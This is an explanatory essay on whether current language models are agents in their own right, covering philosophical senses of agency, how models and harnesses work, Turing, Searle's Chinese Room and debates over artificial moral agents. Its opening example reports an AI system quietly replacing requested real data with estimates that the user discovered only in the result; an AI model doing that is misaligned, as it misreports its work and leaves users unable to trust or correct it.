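# Whether Current Language Models Are Agents in Their Own Right or Depend on Human Actors

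## What is being asked, and how a language model is made to act

Philosophers of action and of artificial intelligence disagree about whether current language models are agents in their own right. A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since about 2023, companies have also connected the models to software that lets them run programs, search the web and edit files, and engineers call the result an AI agent. Some philosophers hold that such a system can be an agent in its own right, meaning that what it does counts as its own action and not only as the action of the people who built it, wrote its instructions and started it. Others hold that only those people act.

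In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a request of a few sentences. He wanted a map showing how far a traveller can get from a chosen city in a given time. The model proposed imitating the first such map, from 1881. Mollick agreed, and the model then worked for several hours on its own. By Mollick's account, in One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, it started other AI models as helpers, which collected data on more than 2,200 flights, along with rail timetables and road speeds. It wrote the program while they searched, then started more helpers to check the code.

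Mollick had asked for real data, but for Greenland and many other remote places the map held only estimates. Mollick did not decide that estimates would do, and learned of the choice only from the result. Nobody at Anthropic decided it either, since nobody there was following the job. The natural description is that the system decided, which is the claim in dispute. Mollick compares the user's new position to that of a patron who commissions work from a studio and never visits it. The comparison fits how the work feels, but it assumes that the system can answer for its work as a studio's painters can, which a sceptic would deny.

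### Four senses of "agent"

Computer scientists would readily call the map-builder an agent, but the label commits them to little. In the 1995 edition of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counted as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, a definition that includes a thermostat. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), complains that the textbook's later edition opens with the premise that artificial systems are agents and never defends it. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, is more forgiving, noting that AI research often uses the word without presupposing subjectivity or any robust moral responsibility. Some computer scientists also recognise a "strong" notion of agency, which adds beliefs and intentions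 to the "weak" one. The usage does no harm inside the field, but it causes trouble when someone infers from it that a system has a will or can be blamed.

Philosophers use "agency" in at least four senses, the least demanding of which is minimal agency. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde roughly describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, within an environment. They draw three conditions from this description.

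- **Individuality.** The system must mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it handy to group them.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be a source of activity and not merely undergo what happens to it. Spending energy is a poor test of this, because a gliding bird spends hardly any and still steers.
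- **Normativity.** The system must regulate its activity by some norm, so that it can do well or badly. A tremor starts inside the patient's own body, but the patient is not trying to achieve anything by it.

The main example of an agent is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. *Transforming Agency* (2024), a later paper that applies the same three conditions to language models, also treats this as the paradigm case. A bacterium keeps itself in existence, moves under its own power, and finds food or dies. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, but most machines fail to meet their conditions. They remark that a robot usually counts as one thing only because its parts are mechanically connected and a designer or observer has some use for the whole.

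So "minimal" here means minimal in mental equipment, and the standard may still be very hard for an artefact to meet. Others set a lower standard. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason to deny some claim to agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up, or to a sponge larva that swims toward light and picks a spot on the reef. They treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, an approach that other researchers have turned into scoring scales. The two camps disagree about whether an agent only has to pursue a goal or whether the goal also has to matter to it. The dispute over language models therefore begins with the requirements for even the simplest agents, before any question about minds is raised.

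Intentional agency requires a mind, or at least states of the kind minds have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson with establishing the standard conception of action around 1960. On this conception, to act is fundamentally to do something intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. If you switch on the light and alert a burglar without meaning to, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because you switched on the light intentionally and that was the same event. Davidson's work also laid the groundwork for the standard theory, on which an act is intentional when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions make it reasonable from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way. This last requirement excludes cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of a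 companion on the rope and is so unnerved by the thought that the rope slips. The climber's desire and belief caused the grip to loosen, but the climber did not let go on purpose.

Philosophers dispute what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe such states wherever doing so lets us predict behaviour well. By that test Fable 5 has a strong claim to have them, since we can predict much of what it does by saying that it wants to finish the map and thinks the Greenland figures are good enough. Most defenders of the standard theory are stricter. They require that the system actually have the right internal states with the right contents, and observing it from outside cannot settle whether it does. Wong finds the same division in research on agency generally. Some researchers look at how a system behaves, while others start with undoubted agents, ask what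 internal organisation makes them agents, and look for it in other systems.

"Autonomous" is the most ambiguous of the four. Engineers use it to mean that a system runs without supervision. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) separates two philosophical meanings: self-regulation, which even single-celled organisms have, and self-governance, which the paper attributes to humans. It also describes an intermediate kind, in creatures whose reactions depend on what they have learned as individuals and not only on their species' dispositions. To explain self-governance, philosophers have used something like Harry Frankfurt's 1971 idea that a person has desires about desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. In Mollick's most ambitious project, Fable 5 wrote a 19-page design for a piece of research software and then spent nine and a half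 hours building it. This is impressive autonomy in the engineers' sense but weak evidence of self-governance, because a system could work unsupervised for a year without ever evaluating whether the job was worth doing.

A moral agent, finally, can act for moral reasons, and others can hold it responsible for what it does.

Ordinary cases show how the four senses differ. A thermostat is an agent by the textbook definition but by hardly any other, since the householder chose the temperature and nothing goes badly for the thermostat if the room stays cold. A dog easily meets the three conditions for minimal agency. Most owners would add that it fetches the lead because it wants a walk, although Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs or desires. Nobody holds a dog legally responsible for stealing food. A toddler throws a cup from the high chair to see it fall and learns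 from the result, but does not yet weigh that wish against others, and the parents are held responsible. Exactly when an infant becomes an agent is also an open question, as Wong notes. An ordinary adult is an agent in all four senses, at least when awake and sober.

In these examples, each sense of agency depends on the earlier ones. A language model doesn't fit this pattern, because it has command of language, which Davidson considered necessary for having any beliefs, but it is doubtful whether it has the kind of agency the bacterium has.

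Three further terms concern consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. It is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for report and for guiding behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995. A machine might have states that are access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness and means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. None of the four senses of agency includes any of these in its definition, so the claim that agency, especially moral agency, requires one of them needs a separate argument.

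### From the next word to the next action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_i−1). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which the model may give the highest probability to "be".

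A separate piece of software then picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. It can always pick the most probable token, but it usually draws at random according to the probabilities. For example, the candidates after "The raccoon stole the" might be "coin" at 60 percent, "donut" at 30 and "fish" at 10. A setting called temperature, T, makes the probabilities more or less even by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. At T = 1 they don't change, and at T = 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. Because the draw is random, the same request can lead to different results. This randomness alone doesn't show that the model isn't an agent, because the relevant question is where the probabilities come from.

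A language model is trained in two main stages. In pre-training, engineers run the network over a large body of text, often trillions of words, and compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is −log P(correct token). With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 90 percent, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1 percent. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this a huge number of times. The result is a base model, which can continue any text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction. If asked a question, it may well produce more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

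Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Engineers train it first on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its answers, so that helpful and harmless replies become more probable. The most advanced models then go through another stage of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, and a checking program or another model scores each one. The algorithm raises the probability of the token sequences in better-than-average attempts and lowers it for those in worse ones. In this stage the model learns to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

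In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, people specify what counts as success, but there need not be any human example of how to achieve it. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy" in the argument that language models only predict tokens because that is how they learned. The argument ignores post-training, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. By the same reasoning, natural selection would show that people do nothing except reproduce. Their point answers a bad argument against agency, but it doesn't show that language models are agents. They also report evidence that the steps a model writes out can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is right. This matters for the standard theory of action because steps that read like reasons for acting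 may not be what produced the act.

A language model by itself only emits text. A second program, the harness, lets it act on files and websites. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness assembles a text containing standing instructions, the task and a list of available tools, and passes it to the model. The model's reply may include a command in an agreed format, such as one to run a test. The harness runs the command, adds the outcome to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no command or the job reaches a limit on time or money. The model stores nothing between calls, so its only record of the job is the text the harness sends it. The whole arrangement is called an agent system.

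*One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) is a full record of one such loop. The programmer Simon Willison asked for a browser game about thieving raccoons. The system wrote a first version, opened it in a browser at desktop width and then at phone width, took screenshots, found that the raccoon was invisible at phone width, and fixed the fault without anyone telling it that something was wrong. This is also what van Duijn and colleagues mean by an agent, which is something that acts, observes the effect and adapts what it does next.

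### The model, the character and the running system

When people ask whether "Claude" or "ChatGPT" is an agent, they may have any of three things in mind.

One is the trained model, a large file of numbers. Copies of it serve many users at once, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. If the trained model is the agent, then the same agent was drawing Mollick's map while helping strangers with their tax returns, and no information passed between the conversations.

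Another is the character that the model presents. Post-training produces an assistant with a name, a manner and fairly steady preferences, which refers to itself as "I". Most users who say that Claude decided something mean this character. The same weights will also write as a pirate, or as two people quarrelling, if prompted to, which makes the character look like a role in a play, and a role does not do anything. The analogy is imperfect, however, because text written in the assistant's voice can have real effects. If that text is a command to delete a file and it is passed to a harness, the file is deleted.

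The third candidate is the running system, which consists of the model, harness, tools and growing record of one job. It has a beginning and an end, receives the results of what it does, and corrects itself. Of the three candidates, it has the best claim to be doing anything, but its boundary is the hardest to draw. Fable 5 started helper models for the map, which could be counted as parts of the agent or as its subcontractors. Willison's system used an image generator belonging to OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, to make its pictures. One can draw the boundary in several places, each convenient for some purpose, and the "workplace" of table, pen and lamp has the same problem. A defender can answer that companies and orchestras act despite having flexible boundaries, although they have people in them.

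The choice of candidate affects the arguments, and it is easy to apply a claim about one candidate to another by mistake. Someone might show that a file of weights has no goals and then speak as if the running system had none, or treat the steadiness of the character as a property of a job that ended after nine hours.

### Where people come in

People are involved in every agent system in at least six ways, all of which appear in Willison's game. People wrote most of the text the model learned from. Staff at Anthropic chose what post-training would reward, and the company wrote the coding tool's standing instructions, or system prompt. Willison supplied the task and the permissions, which included a place to store the code and an access key for the image generator. He could also have stopped the job at any moment, but it ran until the system reported that it was finished.

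Willison told the system to work independently and to ask for no further design decisions. He did not mention a dog, but from the third night of the game a hound patrols the yards and tracks the player by smell, even when the player is out of sight. The hound is hard to credit entirely to the system, because Willison had asked for a game that was "a little surprising".

Chai and Railton describe this as the general pattern for now: people mostly set the end goal, and the system works out sub-goals and plans. How much people do beyond that varies a great deal. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a coding system that reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other AI agents, and repeats the process until all of them approve. People may review the changes but do not have to, and they can intervene but seldom need to. Anyone who says that the people in charge are the real agents has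 to say whether the power to intervene is enough to make them so when they do not use it.

Two days after the first experiment, Willison gave the same prompt to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running in OpenAI's coding tool. It produced a different and better game, in which the player frees two captured raccoons from a museum and climbs on top of them to steal a Golden Sardine. Because the prompt was the same both times, it cannot explain the differences between the games. Those must come from the models, the software around them, chance, or choices made by staff at the two companies, none of whom were planning a game about raccoons.

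## Turing's two objections and Searle's weak and strong AI, 1950 to 1995

Long before anyone had built a machine that could hold a conversation, critics objected that machines feel nothing and only do what people tell them to do. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered both objections in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. Turing was writing about thinking rather than agency, but both objections have since become arguments about agency with only small changes.

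### Jefferson's sonnet and Lovelace's engine

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. Jefferson allowed that a machine might signal pleasure or grief, but considered that an easy trick.

Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, people adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. Turing then imagined an oral examination of the sonnet-writing machine. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants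 to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call this an easy trick if the machine could keep giving such answers.

This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but Jefferson didn't need to demand it. He could judge other minds by evidence and still count more than conversation as evidence, such as the fact that other people have brains like his own. Turing also admitted that there was some mystery about consciousness, and thought only that we could answer the question about the game without solving it. That may be true of the game, but Turing did not discuss the separate question of whether it is also true of moral agency.

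The other objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published a translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. In long notes to the translation, Lovelace wrote that the machine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The physicist Douglas Hartree had already pointed out that this does not rule out building a machine that learns, and Turing agreed that Lovelace was going by the evidence then available. Turing added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate something.

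One version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he was hurried and careless in calculating what they would do. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the next one. But surprise is weak evidence of agency, since the weather also surprises people. Turing expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for the surprise, and he had no very good answer to them.

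Turing gave the more important reply near the end of the paper. He estimated that writing a program for the game by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, and proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it instead. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely. He noted that these definitions do not assume the machine has feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

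Reinforcement learning in language models uses the same idea on a far larger scale. Nobody at Anthropic could have written out the instructions by which Claude Fable 5 produced Willison's raccoon game. So if Lovelace's remark means that a computer does only what people know how to spell out for it, the remark is false of language models, though it was true of the Engine.

The objection can also mean that whatever a machine does comes from something people put into it, whether or not they foresaw the result. No improvement in machines could refute that, and a recent argument that an AI system's goals belong to people starts from a similar idea. Turing replied to this version too, writing that nobody can be certain their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in" them by teaching. If being taught were enough to make a person's actions someone else's, most of what adults do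 would belong to their parents and schoolteachers.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) for two claims about what programming a computer achieves, not for two kinds of computer. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind that lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind". It literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

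Searle's example of strong AI was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Schank's program could answer that he did not eat it, though this was not stated in the story, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story.

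Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with more rules for which symbols to hand back in response. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the rules the program. Eventually the rules become so good, and Searle so practised at following them, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. The same people also send in stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, the two sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

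The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle pointed out that his argument does not depend on the details of Schank's programs, and it covers language models as well. A language model contains no script about restaurants, but running one consists of arithmetic, which a person could do on paper. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token, which would take a person more than 6,000 years at one per second.

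Some critics think this slowness makes the room look mindless. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared it to waving a magnet in the dark. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, but a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible ones, so a person who trusted the demonstration would wrongly reject the electromagnetic theory of light. The comparison gives us reason to be wary of our reaction to the room, but it does not show that the same program would understand anything if it ran quickly.

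Searle had presented the argument at several universities and reported the usual replies. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that a person could memorise the rules, do every calculation mentally and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still would not know that any of the symbols meant "hamburger". Searle also thought that the reply would attribute understanding to too many things. The stomach, for example, processes information at some level of description, but nobody wants to say that it understands.

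Searle's answer about memorising rests on a questionable inference, that if the person does not understand, no part of the person can. Jack Copeland has objected that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them if asked. Others argue that running the program might create a second mind, distinct from both Searle and the room. David Cole asks us to imagine that the questions in Chinese include "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's or reflect his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is whoever has that height and ate that breakfast. This is close to the view that the agent in a chatbot is the character rather than the file of weights or the running system. But these replies show only that Searle has not excluded a second mind. They give no reason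 to believe in one beyond the quality of the answers, which Searle argued is not enough to show understanding.

The robot reply is more relevant to systems that act. It holds that a computer inside a robot, receiving pictures from a television camera and moving arms and legs, would understand its symbols because they would be connected to the world. Searle first remarked that anyone who makes this reply gives up the idea that understanding is only a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the incoming symbols now come from the camera and some of the outgoing ones drive the motors, but the person in the room doesn't know this and keeps following the rules. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

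A harness does for a language model roughly what the camera and motors do for the robot. On Searle's view, it adds no understanding, however well the system works. Many philosophers disagree because they think a state gets its meaning from its causal connections to things outside it. On such a theory, it matters a good deal whether a system can take a screenshot, find that the raccoon is missing and correct the error.

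Searle admitted that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind. But he thought we should stop doing so once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He was willing to credit dogs with mental states, partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. His argument is as strong in 2026 as it was in 1980, because nothing a computer does by running a program can count against it and all the disputed steps are still in dispute. Asking the machine whether it understands doesn't settle the question either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, in 2024 ChatGPT generated a statement that it understood English words and, minutes later, one agreeing that it lacked genuine comprehension.

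### Original and derived intentionality

In Searle's terms, the room lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. The term covers more than intentions. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. Searle distinguished the original intentionality that thoughts have by their own nature from the derived intentionality of words and other signs. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is about a fever only because people made the scale and know how to read it. Searle wrote that if a computer's symbols seem to be about anything, that is likewise only because its programmers and users take them that way.

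Searle argued that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we describe them in the mental terms we use for ourselves. One could easily go on to claim that a machine's purposes, and therefore its actions, are really ours. Searle did not make that claim in 1980, because his argument was about understanding.

One reply is that all intentionality is derived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Dennett, who applies the test of successful prediction to people too and denies that it reveals any inner property. On this view, a machine that passes the test has intentionality in the only sense that anything does. Few people can accept the implication that their belief that it is raining is about rain only in the sense that it helps somebody predict whether they will take an umbrella.

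Other philosophers keep Searle's distinction but draw it differently. A photograph of Turing is about Turing even if everybody who sees it takes it for someone else, so some aboutness seems not to depend on interpretation. Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not add and that we use them to add. But Dretske's reason was that a state has real content only if it has the right history of natural selection or learning. A hand-built adding machine has no such history, while a language model has at least learned, though it is unclear whether it learned in the right way.

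Searle later tied the distinction to consciousness, holding that states with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. David Chalmers has argued that consciousness was the real issue from the start. If so, the Chinese Room is less of an independent argument than it seems, because it will not persuade anyone who thinks a system can have beliefs without experience.

### Weak and strong agents

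Computer scientists took up the words "weak" and "strong" for a different purpose. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Intelligent Agents* (1995), surveyed a field in which researchers were calling many kinds of software "agents", and separated two ways of using the term. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy.** It operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state.
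- **Social ability.** It interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- **Reactivity.** It perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- **Pro-activeness.** It does more than respond. It takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

The environment need not be physical. One of their examples, the "softbot", is a program that issues ordinary computer commands, such as the one for moving a file, and interprets the output. This description also fits a coding agent in 2026 fairly well, except that it leaves out the language model.

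The strong notion adds concepts that we usually apply to people. Wooldridge and Jennings mention knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and report that some researchers had gone on to emotional agents. An agent in this sense is a system that engineers either think of or build in these terms. If it is enough that engineers find it useful to think of a system as having beliefs, many systems qualify. Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, describes a stricter requirement, that the program must explicitly represent the beliefs, desires and intentions. Checking this requires looking inside the system, while the weak notion can be applied just by watching what the system does. A programmer in the 1990s could point to the part of the program that listed the agent's beliefs. Nobody wrote such a list into a language model, and researchers disagree about whether training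 has produced anything that counts as one.

Neither notion of agency is the same as strong AI. An engineer can write a program with a list labelled "beliefs" and still agree with Searle that the program understands nothing. Both notions also allow an agent to serve other people. Wooldridge and Jennings list "benevolence", the assumption that an agent will always try to do what is asked of it, among the further attributes that researchers in the field sometimes discussed.

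### How "weak" came to mean "narrow"

Many people now use "weak AI" for a system that can do only one kind of task and "strong AI" for one that can do nearly anything a person can, which is not how Searle used either term. The change seems to have happened in small steps. The first was from the claim that computers are useful for studying minds to the claim that they only simulate minds, which is how the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains weak AI. People could then use the term for the machines doing the simulating. Each could do only one task, such as playing chess or sorting images, so it was easy to mistake this narrowness for part of the definition.

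Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, distinguishes the classical project of creating intelligence in a computer, to which Searle's terms belong, from "technical AI", a set of methods for tasks such as perception and planning. A minority of researchers wanted to pursue the classical project with the technical methods, usually under the new name of artificial general intelligence, and have held conferences on it since 2008. Because the goal was called "general", "narrow" was the obvious word for any AI that fell short of it, and the distinction between general and narrow AI was easy to confuse with Searle's between strong and weak AI.

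In 1950, Turing warned against assuming that machines are narrow by nature. He wrote that people have seen thousands of machines, each designed for a limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and naturally conclude that all machines must be like that. He attributed many of these limits to the small storage capacity of the machines of the time.

### "Only weak AI, so not an agent"

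People who deny that language models are agents sometimes argue that the models are only weak AI. The essayist chorrocks comes close to this argument in *Why "Virtual Intelligence"?* (revised March 2026), which defines weak AI as the simulation of intelligent behaviour "to perform specific tasks". This definition combines Searle's meaning with the later one. The essay puts language models in a separate category but, as with weak AI, denies that they have genuine mental states. It states that "Strong AI would entail genuine agency" and concludes that today's systems have no agency beyond the engineer's thin sense.

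That argument alone would be invalid. Even if every strong AI would be an agent, it does not follow that only a strong AI could be one. chorrocks also argues that real agents act on commitments that they maintain over time and can revise, and that language models have none. This is a serious claim, but it does not depend on the label "weak AI". The essay also limits the claim to present systems and allows that a future one might qualify as an agent.

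In Searle's sense, a language model cannot "be" weak AI, because weak AI is a claim about the use of computers. People who call a language model weak AI presumably mean that it has no mind. That implies it is not an agent only if agency requires a mind. Intentional agency requires one almost by definition, at least for those who think that beliefs and intentions must be real inner states, but minimal agency does not, or the bacterium in the sugar gradient would not be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to exhibit genuine agency, and that some philosophers explain agency without any appeal to mental causes. People who conclude that a language model is not an agent therefore need to specify which kind of agency they mean, and they usually don't.

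One can also accept everything sceptics say about the machine's mind and still call it an agent. Floridi (2023) holds that language models have no intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability, and describes them as a decoupling of agency from intelligence. Either claim may be wrong, but the two do not contradict each other, as they would if having no mind meant not being an agent.

Searle's argument also does not fully establish the starting point, that language models have no minds. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. But he agreed that a machine could think, since brains are machines, and called it an empirical question whether materials unlike ours could produce the same effects. So on his own terms, the physical process in a data centre might have the causal powers that the program lacks, though he saw no reason to believe it. Anyone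 who says that language models certainly have no minds would have to show that the process lacks those powers too.

If "weak" means narrow, the inference fails for a simpler reason. A bacterium does far fewer things than a chess program, yet it is the standard example of a minimal agent. A system can also be general without being much of an agent. A base model can continue a text on almost any subject, but it does nothing until somebody gives it more text. "Narrow" also no longer fits, because the word described programs that could play chess but not draughts. Fable 5 drew Mollick's travel map, designed and built a piece of research software, and made a game about raccoons, though it still does some things badly.

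In the 1995 sense, "weak" describes a notion of agency, and any system that satisfies the weak notion is an agent in that sense. Willison's system plainly satisfied most of it. It worked for long stretches without intervention, reacted to its own screenshots, and added a hound on its own initiative. Mollick's system gave instructions to other models and used their replies, which is social ability of a sort. A chatbot that waits for each question fits the notion less well, especially on pro-activeness. Whether any of these systems satisfies the strong notion depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions or is only convenient to describe that way.

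The weak notion falls far short of agency in one's own right. A program that starts at midnight, checks which files have changed, negotiates with a server and copies them across arguably has all four properties. Yet if it copies the wrong files, nobody wonders whether the mistake was the program's own doing or its programmer's.

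## The dispute over artificial moral agents, 2004 to 2008

When a computer harms someone, people usually look for a person to blame, but with a large system they may not find one. Over two years in the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six cancer patients massive overdoses that contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. The analysts who studied the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

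Partly because of such difficulties, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a program could be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They required a moral agent only to be a source of good or evil, which is less than most philosophers require. The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers can never be moral agents.

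### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders thought that people disagree about what an agent is because they describe the same thing at different levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, the features an observer has chosen to track, each with a definite range of values. Floridi restated the argument in a later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, and illustrated it with three people discussing a vehicle. A man who tinkers with engines notes that the engine is not the original, a collector notes that the vehicle has had one owner, and an economist notes that the spare parts are expensive. All three are correct, but each would build a different model of the vehicle.

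At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, which even a clock can do. It is adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The most instructive example is Menace, which Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of the roughly 300 positions it can face, holding beads in a different colour for each legal move. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position, and its colour determines the move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a tie, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four.

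If the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three possible openings (corner, side and centre), Menace opens in the centre a third of the time. If it opens there and loses, the chance that it does so again falls to 3 in 11, or 27 percent. A draw instead raises the chance to 38 percent and a win to 47 percent, and after enough games Menace never loses.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on how much the observer can see. A spectator at a single game sees it respond to the opponent and make choices of its own, but can't see it learn, so at that level it fails the third criterion, adaptability. A spectator at a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also look into the boxes sees that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead and then adjusting the beads, and that only the contents of the boxes change.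 At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

Whether a language model in use seems to adapt also depends on what the observer can see. During a long job, a user sees it try something, fail and change its approach, which looks like adaptation, while an engineer who can see the whole system sees fixed weights and a text that keeps getting longer.

It is strange for agency to depend on the level at which a system is described. Floridi holds that when a company hides a program's code from users, the appropriate level for them leaves the code out. If the company published the code, the program could stop being an agent without behaving any differently. People could also fail to count as agents. An observer who could track every neuron might find only fixed physical laws acting on a changing brain, and would have to conclude that nobody ever adapts. Floridi avoids this by requiring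 a level at which human beings count as agents, but that means he chooses the level partly for the answer it gives.

Floridi thinks levels of abstraction can be ranked by how informative they are or how much they explain, and *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders 2004) separately addresses the charge of relativism. But the ranking depends on what the observer wants to explain. A user who wants to predict the next move may do best to ignore the beads, while one who wants to know whose move it was can't assume that they are irrelevant.

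Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used the method to argue against its inventors by comparing the user's level with the designer's. They treated an artificial agent as controlled by a table that it may be able to modify completely, in part, or not at all. If the agent can't modify the table at all, the designer's level shows how it differs from a human being. They concluded that such an agent is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. If a language model's weights count as its table, most systems in use today belong in this class, because they don't alter their weights while they work. The comparison is imperfect because a designer can't read a model's next action off its weights the way they could look up an entry in a table.

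Grodzinsky and colleagues also argue that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even when the agent can rewrite the whole table and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence against the system's agency, just as a parent who raises a child to steal is responsible for the thefts even though the child commits them.

### Good and evil without blame

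Floridi argues that an artificial agent can be a moral agent by imagining two carers, H and W, seen through a hospital security camera. Both respond to a patient's condition, make their own decisions and revise their methods based on past results. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine. Floridi says that if you can't tell which is which, you should agree that both are moral agents.

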